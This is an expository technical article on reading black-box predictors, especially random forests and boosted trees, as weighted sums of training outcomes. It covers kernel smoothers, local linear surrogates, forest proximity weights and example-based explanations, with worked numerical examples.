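# Local smoothers as approximations and explanations of black-box predictors

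## Smoothers, kernels and local explanations

In statistics and machine learning, a black box is a predictor whose outputs anyone can compute but whose workings are too complex to read directly. Random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees, and neural networks are common examples. For some black boxes, the prediction at a new input equals a weighted sum of the training outcomes, with weights that depend on the input. If most of the weight falls on training cases similar to the new input, the black box resembles a local average, a much older and simpler tool.

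Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Forest Guided Smoothing*, built on that resemblance. They used a random forest's weights to construct a simpler local model, called a surrogate, and then studied the surrogate in place of the forest. Building a surrogate is easier than working out how much it reveals about the black box. The tools for the second task come from the theory of smoothing.

### Predictions as weighted sums

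Suppose the training data hold $n$ cases, each with an input $x_i$ and an outcome $y_i$, and someone wants a prediction at an input $x$, the query point. A smoother is any method whose prediction there has the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x)\, y_i .$$

The numbers $s_i(x)$ are the smoother weights, one per training case. A different query point brings a different set of weights.

In $k$-nearest-neighbour regression, the $k$ training inputs closest to $x$ each get weight $1/k$ and the others get zero. The prediction is the nearest point's outcome, including its noise, when $k=1$, and the mean of all training outcomes, for every $x$, when $k=n$.

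The kernel average, which Nadaraya and Watson proposed independently in 1964, replaces the sudden drop from $1/k$ to zero with a gradual decline. A kernel $K$ is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs, and each weight is a case's score divided by the total:

$$s_i(x) = \frac{K(|x_i - x|/b)}{\sum_j K(|x_j - x|/b)} .$$

The bandwidth $b$ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. A common choice of kernel is the Gaussian, $K(s) = \exp(-s^2/2)$, which Chen and Shah (2018) give as an example in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*.

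In an invented example, a courier's deliveries over 1, 2 and 3 kilometres took 10, 13 and 16 minutes, and the query point is a new delivery of 1 kilometre. With a bandwidth of 1 km, the three scores are 1, 0.607 and 0.135. Dividing each by their sum, 1.742, gives weights of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, and the prediction is about 11.5 minutes. The table adds two other bandwidths and, in its last row, a method explained in the next subsection.

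| Smoother at 1 km | Weight of 1 km case | Weight of 2 km case | Weight of 3 km case | Prediction (minutes) | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel average, b = 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 10.4 | 0.79 |
| Kernel average, b = 1 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 11.5 | 0.46 |
| Kernel average, b = 3 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 12.8 | 0.34 |
| Local linear, b = 1 | 0.93 | 0.13 | −0.07 | 10.0 | 0.89 |

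The three times lie exactly on a line, 7 minutes plus 3 per kilometre, so the right answer is 10 minutes. Every kernel average overshoots because the other two deliveries went farther and took more time, and the overshoot grows with the bandwidth. This error is called bias because it would persist, on average, over many training sets.

Narrowing the bandwidth reduces it but increases the variance of the prediction. If the outcomes carry uncorrelated noise with a common variance $\sigma^2$, the prediction's variance is $\sigma^2 \sum_i s_i(x)^2$, as Shalizi (2019) derives in *Regression*. The last column shows that sum rising as the weights concentrate on one case. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) interprets the reciprocal of this sum as an effective number of nearest neighbours when the weights sum to one, since for $k$-nearest neighbours it equals $k$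 exactly. The kernel average above uses about 1.3 effective neighbours at the narrowest bandwidth and 3.0 at the widest.

No single bandwidth is best everywhere. Chen and Shah describe two ways a local average can go wrong: it may include too few outcomes for their noise to cancel, or it may include cases far enough away that the true function has changed. How far the average can extend before this happens depends on how fast the function varies around the query point. *Improving Random Forests by Smoothing* (2025) illustrates both errors with a curve that has one sharp peak, where heavy smoothing flattens the peak and light smoothing fits the noise. The classical remedy is to vary the bandwidth with location.

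### Local linear regression and negative weights

A kernel average is the answer to a fitting problem: find the single constant that best matches the outcomes near $x$, counting each squared error in proportion to its kernel score. Local linear regression fits a line (or, with several inputs, a plane) in place of the constant. It minimises

$$\sum_{i} K(|x_i - x|/b)\,\bigl(y_i - \beta_0 - \beta^{T}(x_i - x)\bigr)^2 .$$

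Because the inputs enter as displacements from $x$, the prediction at $x$ is the intercept $\beta_0$. The coefficients in $\beta$ are the local slopes, one per input, and estimate the derivatives of the underlying function at $x$. Shalizi (2024), in *Moving Beyond Conditional Expectations*, points out that the method is still a linear smoother, since the solution is linear in the outcomes, but is no longer strictly a kernel average.

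The difference is in the weights. For one input, Das and Politis (2017), in *Nonparametric estimation of the conditional distribution at regression boundary points*, write them as proportional to

$$K_i\,\bigl(1 - c\,(x - x_i)\bigr), \qquad c = \frac{\sum_j K_j (x - x_j)}{\sum_j K_j (x - x_j)^2},$$

where $K_i$ is the kernel score of case $i$. The number $c$ measures how lopsided the data are around the query point. If the cases balance on either side, $c$ is zero and the kernel average comes back. In the courier's data every other case lies on the same side, $c$ is about −0.76, and the factor for the 3 km delivery is about −0.53. Hence its weight of −0.07 in the table.

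A fitted line needs negative weights to extrapolate. With only two cases, at $x_1 < x_2$, the line passes through both, and the weight on the first is $(x_2 - x)/(x_2 - x_1)$. This weight is between 0 and 1 when $x$ lies between the two cases, and negative when $x$ is beyond $x_2$. For example, the line predicts the time of a 3 km delivery as twice the 2 km time minus the 1 km time, $2 \times 13 - 10 = 16$, which is correct.

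Das and Politis discuss an adjustment by Hansen, who replaced negative weights with zeros and rescaled the rest. He did this because negative weights can push an estimated probability below 0 or above 1. In the two-case example, the adjustment would return 13 minutes, the outcome of the nearer case, and lose the trend.

Local linear regression can follow a trend at the edge of the data, which a kernel average cannot. According to Shalizi, the two have the same variance in large samples, but in the table, with three data points and the query at the edge, the variance of local linear regression is nearly twice the kernel average's. Its weights are also harder to interpret. The course notes *Kernel regression estimation* stress that local linear weights sum to one but do not form a weighted mean. They therefore cannot be read as shares of the prediction. In the example, the 3 km delivery has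 a negative weight, so if it had taken longer, the predicted time for 1 km would have been shorter.

### The bandwidth matrix

One bandwidth is not enough for several inputs, because they come in different units and the function may change quickly along one and hardly at all along another. A symmetric, positive definite bandwidth matrix $H$ handles both problems. The kernel score of case $i$ then depends on the length of the rescaled displacement $H^{-1}(x_i - x)$. If the courier also records parcel weight, a diagonal matrix with entries 2 km and 10 kg makes a difference of 2 km count as much as a difference of 10 kg. Off-diagonal entries tilt the neighbourhood, so that cases of equal score lie on a slanted ellipse. The matrix may vary with the query point, so it is often written $H_x$. A single number $h$, the resolution, scales all these matrices by the same factor.

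Bias and variance now depend on the whole matrix. Verdinelli and Wasserman quote approximations that Ruppert and Wand proved in 1994 for local linear regression, for large samples, smooth functions and shrinking bandwidths:

$$\text{bias} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_2(K)\,\mathrm{tr}\bigl(H_x^2\, \mathrm{Hess}(x)\bigr), \qquad \text{variance} \approx \frac{\sigma^2(x)\,R(K)}{n\,|H_x|\,p(x)} .$$

Here $\mu_2(K)$ and $R(K)$ are constants that depend on the shape of the kernel, $\mathrm{Hess}(x)$ is the matrix of the true function's second derivatives, and $p(x)$ is the density of training inputs near $x$. The bias comes from curvature, because a local line fits a straight slope exactly, however steep it is. The variance depends on $n|H_x|p(x)$, which is roughly proportional to the number of cases in the neighbourhood. Multiplying every bandwidth matrix by $h$ multiplies the bias by $h^2$ and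 divides the variance by $h^d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With five inputs, doubling the resolution parameter $h$ multiplies the bias by 4 and divides the variance by 32.

### Linear and adaptive smoothers

*Why do Random Forests Work?* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2024) distinguishes linear smoothers from other smoothers, which matters a good deal for black boxes. In a linear smoother, the weights depend only on the training inputs and the query point, and the training outcomes enter only when the weighted sum is taken. Nearest neighbours, kernel averages with a bandwidth set in advance, and least squares are all linear smoothers. Their predictions are linear in the outcomes but can be highly nonlinear in $x$.

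In an adaptive smoother, the weights depend on the training outcomes. Decision trees are the standard example, because the usual algorithms use the outcomes to choose where to split the data. The prediction still has the form $\sum_i s_i(x) y_i$. Raising outcome $y_j$ by one unit in a linear smoother moves the prediction by exactly $s_j(x)$, but when a tree is refitted after the same change, the splits may move and change all the weights. Curth and colleagues therefore warn that the textbook formulas for variance and for the influence of single cases do not carry over directly to adaptive smoothers.

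The boundary between adaptive and non-adaptive smoothers is less clear in practice. Das and Politis recommend choosing a bandwidth by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each case near the query point from the others and keeps the bandwidth with the smallest error. Because this procedure uses the outcomes, a kernel average tuned this way is, strictly speaking, adaptive. However, the outcomes affect its weights only through one number, the bandwidth, whereas a tree uses them to choose its whole structure.

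### Smoothers that are not local

Weights are local when they fall mostly on training cases close to the query point, under a stated distance. Nothing in the definition of a smoother requires this, and ordinary least squares, the most familiar regression method of all, violates it. With one input and training mean $\bar{x}$, the least-squares line is a smoother with weights

$$s_i(x) = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x - \bar{x})(x_i - \bar{x})}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})^2} .$$

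In this expression, the weight on a case depends on how far $x_i$ lies from the centre of the data and whether it lies on the same side as $x$, not on its distance from the query point. Suppose the courier has made deliveries of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 km and wants a prediction for 5 km. The 10 km delivery gets the largest weight, 0.32, even though it is 5 km from the query, while the 4 km delivery, only 1 km away, gets 0.20.

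This does no harm if the true function is a straight line. Shalizi's 2019 chapter illustrates the problem when it is not, using data that rise over the left half of the range and fall over the right. Cases from each half affect the predictions for the other, so the two trends cancel and the fitted slope is 0.014, close to zero.

Methods designed to be local can also rely on distant points. The $k$ nearest neighbours of a query point in a sparse region may all be far away; Chen and Shah illustrate this with inputs drawn from a bell curve and a query far out in the tail. A Gaussian kernel average has the same problem. With the three original deliveries and a bandwidth of 1 km, it puts practically all the weight on the 3 km case for a query at 20 km and predicts 16 minutes.

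Chen and Shah see the freedom to choose any distance, or learn one from data, as a strength of neighbour methods, and they note that tree ensembles can be read as learning one. But this freedom can make the word "local" meaningless. If we define two inputs as close whenever the predictor gives one a large weight when predicting at the other, every smoother with non-negative weights is local by definition. Calling a smoother local is informative only when the distance is defined independently of those weights, for example on the original inputs in sensible units.

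### What an explanation might answer

People who ask why a predictor gave a certain output may want to know which training cases the prediction rests on, and smoother weights can help show this. For Chen and Shah, a main attraction of nearest-neighbour methods is that a user can look up the neighbours and judge whether they are sensible comparisons, which matters in fields such as medicine.

They may instead want to know which inputs the prediction responds to near $x$, such as whether the predicted time would change if the route were longer or the parcel heavier. Local slopes show this, whereas a list of cases doesn't. In the courier's data the local slope is 3 minutes per kilometre. If all three recorded times were 12 minutes, the slope would be zero, but every weight in the table would stay the same. Neither the slope nor the list of cases gives a causal explanation, because a regression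 can predict effects from causes or causes from effects equally well, as Shalizi notes.

The argument for reading a black box as a local smoother consists of four claims, all of which appear in Verdinelli and Wasserman's paper. The weighted-sum claim is that the prediction can be written as $\sum_i s_i(x) y_i$, which can be checked algebraically, exactly for some predictors and approximately for others. The locality claim is that those weights fall mainly on observations near $x$. The match claim is that a simple smoother's outputs stay close to those of the black box. This property, called fidelity, is separate from whether either one predicts the outcomes well. The explanation claim is that a reader can use the smoother to identify which cases or inputs drive the black box's prediction.

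As already shown, least-squares predictions are weighted sums of the observed outcomes, even though the method is not local. On the courier's three original deliveries, ordinary least squares and local linear regression give identical predictions at every distance, because the times lie on a line. Yet at 1 km the least-squares weights are 0.83, 0.33 and −0.17, while the local weights are 0.93, 0.13 and −0.07. Someone who used either method as a surrogate for the other would get every prediction and the slope right, but would be wrong about how much each delivery contributed.

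## How a random forest's prediction becomes a weighted average

Anyone with a random forest's fitted trees can calculate exactly how much each training case contributed to a prediction, because the contributions follow from the forest's arithmetic.

### Sharing a leaf

A regression tree divides the input space into boxes by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether a route is longer than 2.5 km. The final boxes are its leaves. To predict at a query point $x$, the tree finds the leaf that contains $x$ and returns the mean outcome of the training cases in it. If the leaf holds $N$ cases, each of them has weight $1/N$ and every case outside the leaf has weight zero. A forest of $T$ trees averages the trees' predictions, so it also averages their weights:

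$$s_i(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{x_i \text{ is in } L_t(x)\}}{N_t(x)} .$$

Here $L_t(x)$ is the leaf of tree $t$ that contains the query, and $N_t(x)$ is the number of training cases in that leaf. The weights are never negative and sum to one, so a forest's prediction is a weighted average, unlike a local linear prediction, whose weights can be negative.

Four training cases have inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and outcomes 2, 4, 6 and 12. One tree splits at 2.5, another splits at 3.5, and the query is $x = 2.2$.

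| Weights at x = 2.2 | Case at 1 | Case at 2 | Case at 3 | Case at 4 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree that splits at 2.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Tree that splits at 3.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 4 |
| Forest of both | 5/12 | 5/12 | 2/12 | 0 | 3.5 |

The case at 3 has less than half the weight of the case at 1, even though it is closer to the query (0.8 away rather than 1.2). A Gaussian kernel average would always give the nearer case more weight. In a forest, a case's weight depends on how many trees put a boundary between it and the query, and on how many other cases share the query's leaf. Distance matters only indirectly, because a longer gap leaves more room for a boundary.

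The prediction is also a step function. It stays at 3.5 for every query between 2 and 2.5, then jumps to 6.5 just past the split. A forest therefore has no useful local slope, which is one reason for local linear forests, a variant that fits a line with the same weights.

Most forests, including the version Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, train each tree on a bootstrap sample, which consists of $n$ draws with replacement from the training data. Some cases are drawn several times and others not at all, and a case drawn twice counts twice in its leaf's mean. *Revisiting Forest Proximities via Sparse Leaf-Incidence Kernels* (2026) accounts for this by replacing the 1 in the numerator with the number of times the tree drew the case, and the leaf size with the total number of draws in the leaf. With these changes, the weighted sum still equals the forest's prediction exactly.

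### Neighbourhoods that follow the outcomes

Each split in Breiman's trees makes the outcomes on either side as uniform as possible. With the four cases above, a split at 3.5 leaves a total squared deviation of 8 around the two leaf means, compared with 20 for a split at 2.5 and about 35 for a split at 1.5. A tree grown on all four cases therefore splits at 3.5. The other tree could come from a bootstrap sample that drew the case at 3 twice and missed the case at 4, because the best split for that sample is 2.5.

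With several inputs, the same rule determines the shape of the neighbourhood. Suppose a courier's delivery times depend on distance and hardly at all on parcel weight. Splitting the data by distance usually makes the times on each side much more alike than splitting by weight does, so after many splits the leaves tend to cover a narrow range of distances and a wide range of weights. When the forest predicts the time for a 1 kg parcel going 2 km, a 2 km delivery of a 20 kg parcel may then count as much as a 2 km delivery of a 1 kg parcel. Verdinelli and Wasserman treat such widths as a sign of which inputs matter. The pattern is only a tendency, since many forests let each split choose from a random subset of the inputs, and some subsets contain no relevant ones.

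In the survey *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (2015), Gérard Biau and Erwan Scornet describe which training cases can receive weight in a forest without resampling whose leaves each hold exactly one case. A training case can receive weight only if no other training case lies in the box that has it and the query at opposite corners. Cases that meet this condition are called layered nearest neighbours. Any leaf containing both corners contains the whole box, so if another training case were inside the box, the leaf would hold more than one case. This restriction holds however the trees choose their splits, provided that each split cuts along a single input.

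An empty box can be large. With the query at (0, 0) and training cases at (1, 1), (2, 2) and (5, 0.5), the box for (2, 2) contains (1, 1), so (2, 2) is not eligible for weight. The box for (5, 0.5) is long, thin and empty, so (5, 0.5) is eligible even though it is much farther from the query than (2, 2).

Lin and Jeon (2006), in *Random forests and adaptive nearest neighbors*, had made this idea the basis of a general account. Their potential nearest neighbours extend it to leaves that hold up to $k$ cases, where a few other cases may lie inside the box. A random forest then distributes weight among the potential nearest neighbours, and they showed that the splitting rule determines how. When the splits adapt to the outcomes, the weights follow the local importance of the inputs. This result supports the courier story above, but it depends on adaptive splitting, whereas which cases can receive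 weight depends only on the geometry of the boxes.

Neither result gives the weights in advance. Biau and Scornet note that no general formula exists for the weights of Breiman's original algorithm. We can still compute the weights of a particular fitted forest by counting shared leaves, but any claim about where forest weights usually fall has to rest on experiments or on theorems about simpler forests.

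### When a forest is a kernel method

A kernel average needs a similarity score, and the natural one for a forest is the share of trees in which a case and the query land in the same leaf, often called their proximity. In the four-case example, these scores are 1, 1, 1/2 and 0. Dividing each score by their sum gives weights of 2/5, 2/5, 1/5 and 0, which give a prediction of 3.6.

The forest predicted 3.5. The difference arises because a forest averages within each leaf before averaging over trees, so a case in a crowded leaf counts for less. Scornet (2015), in *Random forests and kernel methods*, studied the version that pools all the leaves first, which he called KeRF, short for kernel based on random forests. If every leaf that contains the query holds the same number of cases, the two methods agree exactly. If the leaf sizes range from $a$ to $b$ and no outcome is negative, he proved that

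$$\left|\frac{\text{forest prediction}}{\text{kernel forest prediction}} - 1\right| \le \frac{b-a}{a} .$$

In the example, where the leaves hold 2 and 3 cases, the bound on the difference is 50 per cent, but the actual difference is under 3 per cent. For leaves of 1 to 5 cases, which are typical of Breiman's forests, the bound is 400 per cent, so the forest's prediction could be five times the kernel forest's without exceeding it. The bound is therefore of little use for ordinary forests, and Scornet's simulations are better evidence. With 500 to 800 cases and between 20 and 1,000 inputs, Breiman's forests and their kernel versions had similar prediction errors.

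Scornet's convergence theorems concern much simpler trees. A centred forest picks an input at random and cuts the box through its middle, while a uniform forest cuts at a random position. Neither uses the data to choose its cuts. Scornet assumed inputs spread evenly over a unit cube, Gaussian noise, and a true function with limited steepness. He also required the number of cuts to grow with the data, but slowly enough for the average number of cases per leaf to grow as well. Under these conditions, the kernel versions converge on the true function. With five inputs, the bound on the centred version's squared error shrinks roughly like $n^{-0.15}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with a best attainable rate of about $n^{-0.29}$. Halving the error bound takes about 88 times as much data at the slower rate and 11 times as much at the faster one.

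The proofs could not use the standard theory for kernel averages because that theory requires the region with positive scores to shrink to a small ball around the query. In a centred forest with two inputs and five cuts per tree, one tree in 32 on average makes all five cuts on the first input, so its leaves span the whole range of the second. Cases at the far end of that range keep a small positive score, and further cuts make such trees rarer without eliminating them. Most of the weight can still be close to the query.

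Scornet acknowledged a gap between these forests and Breiman's. Trees that adapt to the data can be grown until each leaf holds one case, which makes the forest and the kernel forest identical, but then nobody can write an explicit formula for the kernel. If the trees are built without using the data, the kernel sometimes has an explicit formula, but the number of cases per leaf varies, so the kernel forest's predictions may be far from the forest's. The theorems therefore cannot establish that the forests people use have local weights.

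### More smoothing at new inputs

Curth and colleagues approached the question by measuring the weights of fitted forests. For a set of $m$ query points, their effective-parameter measure is

$$p = \frac{n}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x_j)^2 .$$

For non-negative weights that sum to one, $p$ ranges from 1, when every prediction is the mean of all the outcomes, to $n$, when every prediction equals a single case's outcome. In the four-case forest, the squared weights at 2.2 sum to 0.375, which gives 1.5 effective parameters, or about 2.7 effective neighbours.

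Earlier measures of this kind considered only predictions at the training inputs. Curth and colleagues showed what such measures miss with an example of two training cases, one at the lower left of a square and the other at the upper right. A vertical or a horizontal cut separates the cases perfectly, so a tree-building algorithm has to choose between the cuts at random. Either tree reproduces the training outcomes, but the vertical cut groups a query at the upper left with the lower-left case, while the horizontal cut groups it with the upper-right case. A forest containing both trees therefore copies a single case's outcome near each training input and averages the two outcomes at the upper left, where the training data don't determine the boundary.

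They then tested this on simulated data with five inputs and 500 training cases, repeating the experiment ten times. They grew trees to full depth without bootstrapping, so that each leaf held one case. At the training inputs, every forest used exactly 500 effective parameters, however many trees it had. At new inputs, the number fell as they added trees, and fell further when they made the splits more random. Shallower trees showed a smaller gap between training and new inputs. When the researchers moved the test inputs farther from the training inputs, the same forests smoothed more. The Gaussian kernel average in the courier example instead smoothed less when the query was far away, putting nearly all its weight on one delivery.

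Their measure shows how many cases share the weight, but not how close those cases are. A forest could spread its weight over twenty close cases or twenty scattered ones with the same $p$. The result is therefore evidence about the number of cases in the neighbourhood, and the locality claim needs a separate check against a stated distance.

The result also affects how to explain predictions for training cases. In a fully grown forest without bootstrapping, the case itself gets all the weight, which explains nothing. With bootstrapping, a large sample omits any given case about 37 per cent of the time, so the case still gets roughly 63 per cent of the weight in its own prediction. *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities* (2022) reduces this to zero by using only the trees that did not train on the case. The resulting RF-GAP weights exactly reproduce the forest's out-of-bag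 predictions, which practitioners use to estimate its error on new data.

### Zero weight, real influence

Forest weights reproduce the fitted forest's predictions exactly, but a forest is an adaptive smoother, so different training outcomes could have moved the splits and changed the weights. Consider a single tree that makes one split on the four cases. It splits at 3.5 and predicts 4 at the query 2.2, with zero weight on the case at 4. Lowering that case's outcome from 12 to 6 and refitting the tree moves the best split to 2.5 and reduces the prediction to 3. The case at 4 has zero weight in both fits, but changing its outcome affects the prediction because the new split removes the case at 3 from the query's leaf.

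Sample splitting uses one half of the training data to choose the splits and the other half to supply the outcomes that the leaves average. The outcomes in the second half don't affect the splits, so the forest is a linear smoother of those outcomes. Sample splitting also prevents a noisy outcome from causing a split that isolates it and then counting toward the mean of the resulting leaf.

This has another drawback besides the smaller samples. Every case in the splitting half now influences the prediction without receiving any weight, as the case at 4 did, so a list of weighted cases omits them all. If each tree divides the data separately, a given case helps place splits in some trees and enters averages in others. The forest as a whole is then adaptive again, although no single tree uses an outcome twice.

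Sample splitting does not make the textbook variance formula reliable either. In an appendix, Curth and colleagues compared the formula, $\sigma^2 \sum_i s_i(x)^2$, with the variance they observed when they redrew the outcomes and refitted the forest. For ordinary forests, the formula gave values well below the observed variance at new inputs. It worked very well when they built the trees once, from shuffled outcomes, and kept the same trees for every redraw. When they shuffled the outcomes and built new trees each time, it underestimated the variance even more than for ordinary forests, although the splits carried no information about the real outcomes. Most of the missing variance therefore comes from the trees changing between fits, and the trees in a forest that uses sample splitting still change when new data are collected.

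### Votes, boosted trees and treatment effects

Some classification forests take a vote instead of averaging. Each tree votes for the majority class in the query's leaf, and the forest predicts the class with the most votes. The RF-GAP paper shows that a weighted vote among training cases gives the same prediction, but this generally requires each leaf to contain a single class, as leaves in fully grown trees usually do. Suppose there are two classes, and class A makes up 60 per cent of the query's leaf in two trees and none of it in a third. Class A wins the forest's vote by two to one, but its average share is only 40 per cent, so the weighted vote picks the other class. Curth and colleagues restrict their analysis to trees that average.

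Boosted trees do average, but in sequence: each new tree fits the errors that the earlier trees left. Geertsema and Lu (2023), in *AXIL*, which they revised in 2026, derive the exact weights for boosting with squared error, holding the fitted trees fixed. Write $\ell_t(x)$ for the leaf weights of tree $t$ at the query, $\ell_{t,j}(x)$ for the one that belongs to case $j$, and $\lambda$ for the learning rate, which shrinks each tree's contribution. The weights after $t$ trees are

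$$s^{(t)}(x) = s^{(t-1)}(x) + \lambda\Bigl(\ell_t(x) - \sum_j \ell_{t,j}(x)\, s^{(t-1)}(x_j)\Bigr).$$

The sum inside the brackets is the correction term. Tree $t$ averages errors rather than outcomes, so the formula has to subtract the weights already used in the earlier predictions for the cases in the leaf. Curth and colleagues give an equivalent correction.

The four cases show its effect when the predictions start at the overall mean, 6, and $\lambda = 1$ for simplicity. The tree that splits at 2.5 lowers the prediction at 2.2 to 3 and leaves errors of −1, 1, −3 and 3 for the four cases. The tree that splits at 3.5 puts the query with the cases at 1, 2 and 3, whose mean error is −1, so the final prediction is 2. The weights on the four outcomes are 1/2, 1/2, 1/6 and −1/6. The case at 4 never shares a leaf with the query, but a higher outcome there would lower the prediction because it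 would raise the first tree's estimate for the case at 3. With $\lambda = 0.5$, all four weights are positive.

Boosted weights still sum to one, but they are not shares of a prediction, and cases that share no leaf with the query can also receive weight. Geertsema and Lu note that the exact form covers classification forests that average, with their trees held fixed, but not the usual boosted classifiers, which use a logarithmic loss and transform the outcomes nonlinearly.

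Causal forests, which estimate how much a treatment changes the outcome for people similar to $x$, need a different conversion. In *Treatment Effect Estimators as Weighted Outcomes*, Knaus (2024) distinguishes the forest weights, which a standard R package can return, from the weight each person's outcome has in the estimated effect. The forest weights only determine the neighbourhood of $x$. In standard implementations, the outcome weights do not sum to one for treated people or to minus one for untreated people, so the estimate is not a difference between two weighted means.

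### Explaining predictions by training cases

A forest's weights show which training cases a prediction is based on. Rosaler, Vamvourellis and colleagues (2023) used them this way in *Enhanced Local Explainability and Trust Scores with Random Forest Proximities*. *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (2025) also uses them to attribute each prediction to nearby training cases, as a step towards estimating how uncertain the prediction is.

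A full list of weights may be too long to read. *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions* (2023) considers two ways to shorten it: keep the $k$ largest weights, or add cases until their combined weight passes a threshold. With both methods, the remaining weights must be rescaled to sum to one. In the four-case forest, keeping the top two cases gives each a weight of one half and changes the prediction from 3.5 to 3, so the shortened list exactly describes a slightly different predictor, not the original forest.

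Koster and Krüger (2024), in *Simplifying Random Forests' Probabilistic Forecasts*, set all but the largest weights to zero and found that the simplified forecasts could match or beat the originals. Their theoretical model suggests that simplifying works best when the ideal forecast has many small weights that the forest estimates poorly. These accuracy results don't establish fidelity to the forest, since a simplified forecast that beats the forest's must differ from it.

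Geertsema and Lu ran one of the few tests of whether such weights identify influential cases. For boosted models on 20 regression datasets, they ranked the training cases by the absolute size of their weights, removed the top-ranked ones, retrained the model and recorded how much the prediction changed. They did the same with rankings from three other attribution methods for boosted trees. Their weights produced the largest change on 14 datasets, tied for the largest on 4 and fell narrowly short on 2. The formula doesn't guarantee this result, because retraining can change the splits. In a separate test, they changed outcomes while holding the trees fixed. Their method matched the true changes exactly because the weights are by definition the sensitivities that this test measures.

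The removal test compares only rankings, so it does not measure how closely a weight predicts the effect of deleting a case. It also used boosted trees, so the result may not hold for random forests. Computing the weights is fast enough for routine use. With 100 trees and 10 million training cases, it took about two minutes for ten predictions.

A list of cases is more helpful to a reader who knows something about them. Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2025), in *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts*, recommend the approach for economic forecasting, where data are scarce and inputs are many, but concede that it is not useful in some other settings, such as large cross-sectional datasets. A likely reason is that economists know a good deal about what happened in late 2008, whereas readers rarely know anything about an individual row in a customer database.

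*LGB+* (2026) uses a boosted model with linear and tree-based parts to forecast US unemployment. In a forecast for near the low point of the Great Recession, the four quarters from spring 2008 to early 2009 had a combined weight of 0.350, more than any other four-quarter window, and most of it came through the linear part. The paper interprets this as an implicit rule that a rapid rise in unemployment tends to continue. That is plausible, but the weights show only that the forecast drew heavily on those quarters. Output, credit and share prices were also moving sharply at the time, and any of them could have made those quarters resemble the one being forecast. Because weights on training cases cannot separate the contributions of different inputs, Rosaler and colleagues pair theirs with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each input.

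## Replacing a black box with local linear models

A forest's weights show which training cases a prediction rests on, but not how the prediction would change with each input. That requires slopes, and a forest's step function has no useful ones. The usual remedy is to fit a local linear model around the query point and read its coefficients. These coefficients describe the data if the model is fit to the observed outcomes, and the black box if it is fit to the black box's outputs.

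### Outcomes or outputs

The forest of two trees from the last section shows the difference between fitting outcomes and fitting outputs. At the query 2.2, it predicts 3.5 from four cases with inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and outcomes 2, 4, 6 and 12. To fit outcomes, we can keep the forest's weights and fit a line instead of taking a mean. To fit outputs, we ignore the outcomes, query the forest at many evenly spaced inputs around 2.2, and fit a line to its predictions. These predictions jump from 3.5 to 6.5 at an input of 2.5.

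| Method at x = 2.2 | Value at the query | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| The forest itself | 3.50 | 0 |
| Line through outcomes, with forest weights | 4.40 | 2.00 |
| Line through outputs within 0.2 of the query | 3.50 | 0 |
| Line through outputs within 0.5 | 4.10 | 2.88 |
| Line through outputs within 1 | 4.55 | 2.05 |

The narrowest fit to the forest's output reproduces the forest's prediction, and its slope of zero is correct because a small change in the input doesn't change that prediction. The line through the outcomes is probably a better guess at the outcome, because the first three cases rise by exactly 2 per unit, but it describes the forest poorly, missing its prediction by 0.9.

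Suppose a programming error adds 10 to every prediction after training. The leaves still hold the same cases, so the weights and the line fitted to the outcomes stay the same, but every line fitted to the predictor's outputs moves up by 10. Someone auditing a deployed model needs the output fit because it describes the predictor, including its errors. A researcher who mainly wants to learn about the data, and who trusts the forest to find good neighbourhoods, may prefer the outcome fit, which describes the data within those neighbourhoods.

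Outcomes are noisy and scarce, so a local linear model fit to them needs a standard error to measure uncertainty about the world. The black box's outputs usually carry no noise, and anyone with access to it can collect as many as they like. After enough queries, the remaining error in a model fit to outputs comes from approximating a function that bends or jumps with a line.

### Lines fitted with forest weights

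Local linear regression on outcomes long predates random forests, and its main weakness is how it chooses neighbours. Coscrato, Inácio and colleagues (2019), in *NLS*, simulated 2,000 cases whose outcome depended on the square of one input. Local linear regression with a Gaussian kernel had a mean squared error of 8.6. When they added five inputs unrelated to the outcome, the error rose to 473. An ordinary kernel includes irrelevant inputs when measuring distance, so cases that agree on the relevant input can be far apart.

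In *Supervised Neighborhoods for Distributed Nonparametric Regression*, Bloniarz, Talwalkar and colleagues (2016) introduced SILO, a form of local linear regression that uses weights from a random forest in place of the kernel scores. They proved that its predictions converge on the true function as the data grow. The outcome line in the table above is a SILO fit, and its gain comes from correcting the forest's lopsided weights. Under those weights the average input is 1.75, not 2.2, and the forest's prediction of 3.5 is exactly right for an input of 1.75. Fitting a line changes the weights on the first three outcomes from 0.42, 0.42 and 0.17 to 0.15, 0.51 and 0.35, which brings the average input to 2.2. The case at 3 now counts more than twice as much as the case at 1, so a list of influential cases taken from the forest would be wrong for the line.

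The correction increases variance, because each input adds a slope to estimate. Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018), in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, compared SILO with ordinary forests on eight public datasets, using outcomes scaled to a standard deviation of one. SILO had the lower error on seven, including housing prices, where the root-mean-square error fell from 0.486 to 0.409. The exception was a music dataset with 70 inputs and 1,059 cases, where the error rose from 0.742 to 0.881. A plane over 70 inputs has 71 coefficients, and a forest's neighbourhood may hold too few cases to determine them. When Plumb and colleagues kept only the inputs that gave the most useful first splits in the trees, between five and six of the 70 on average, the error on the music data fell to 0.764.

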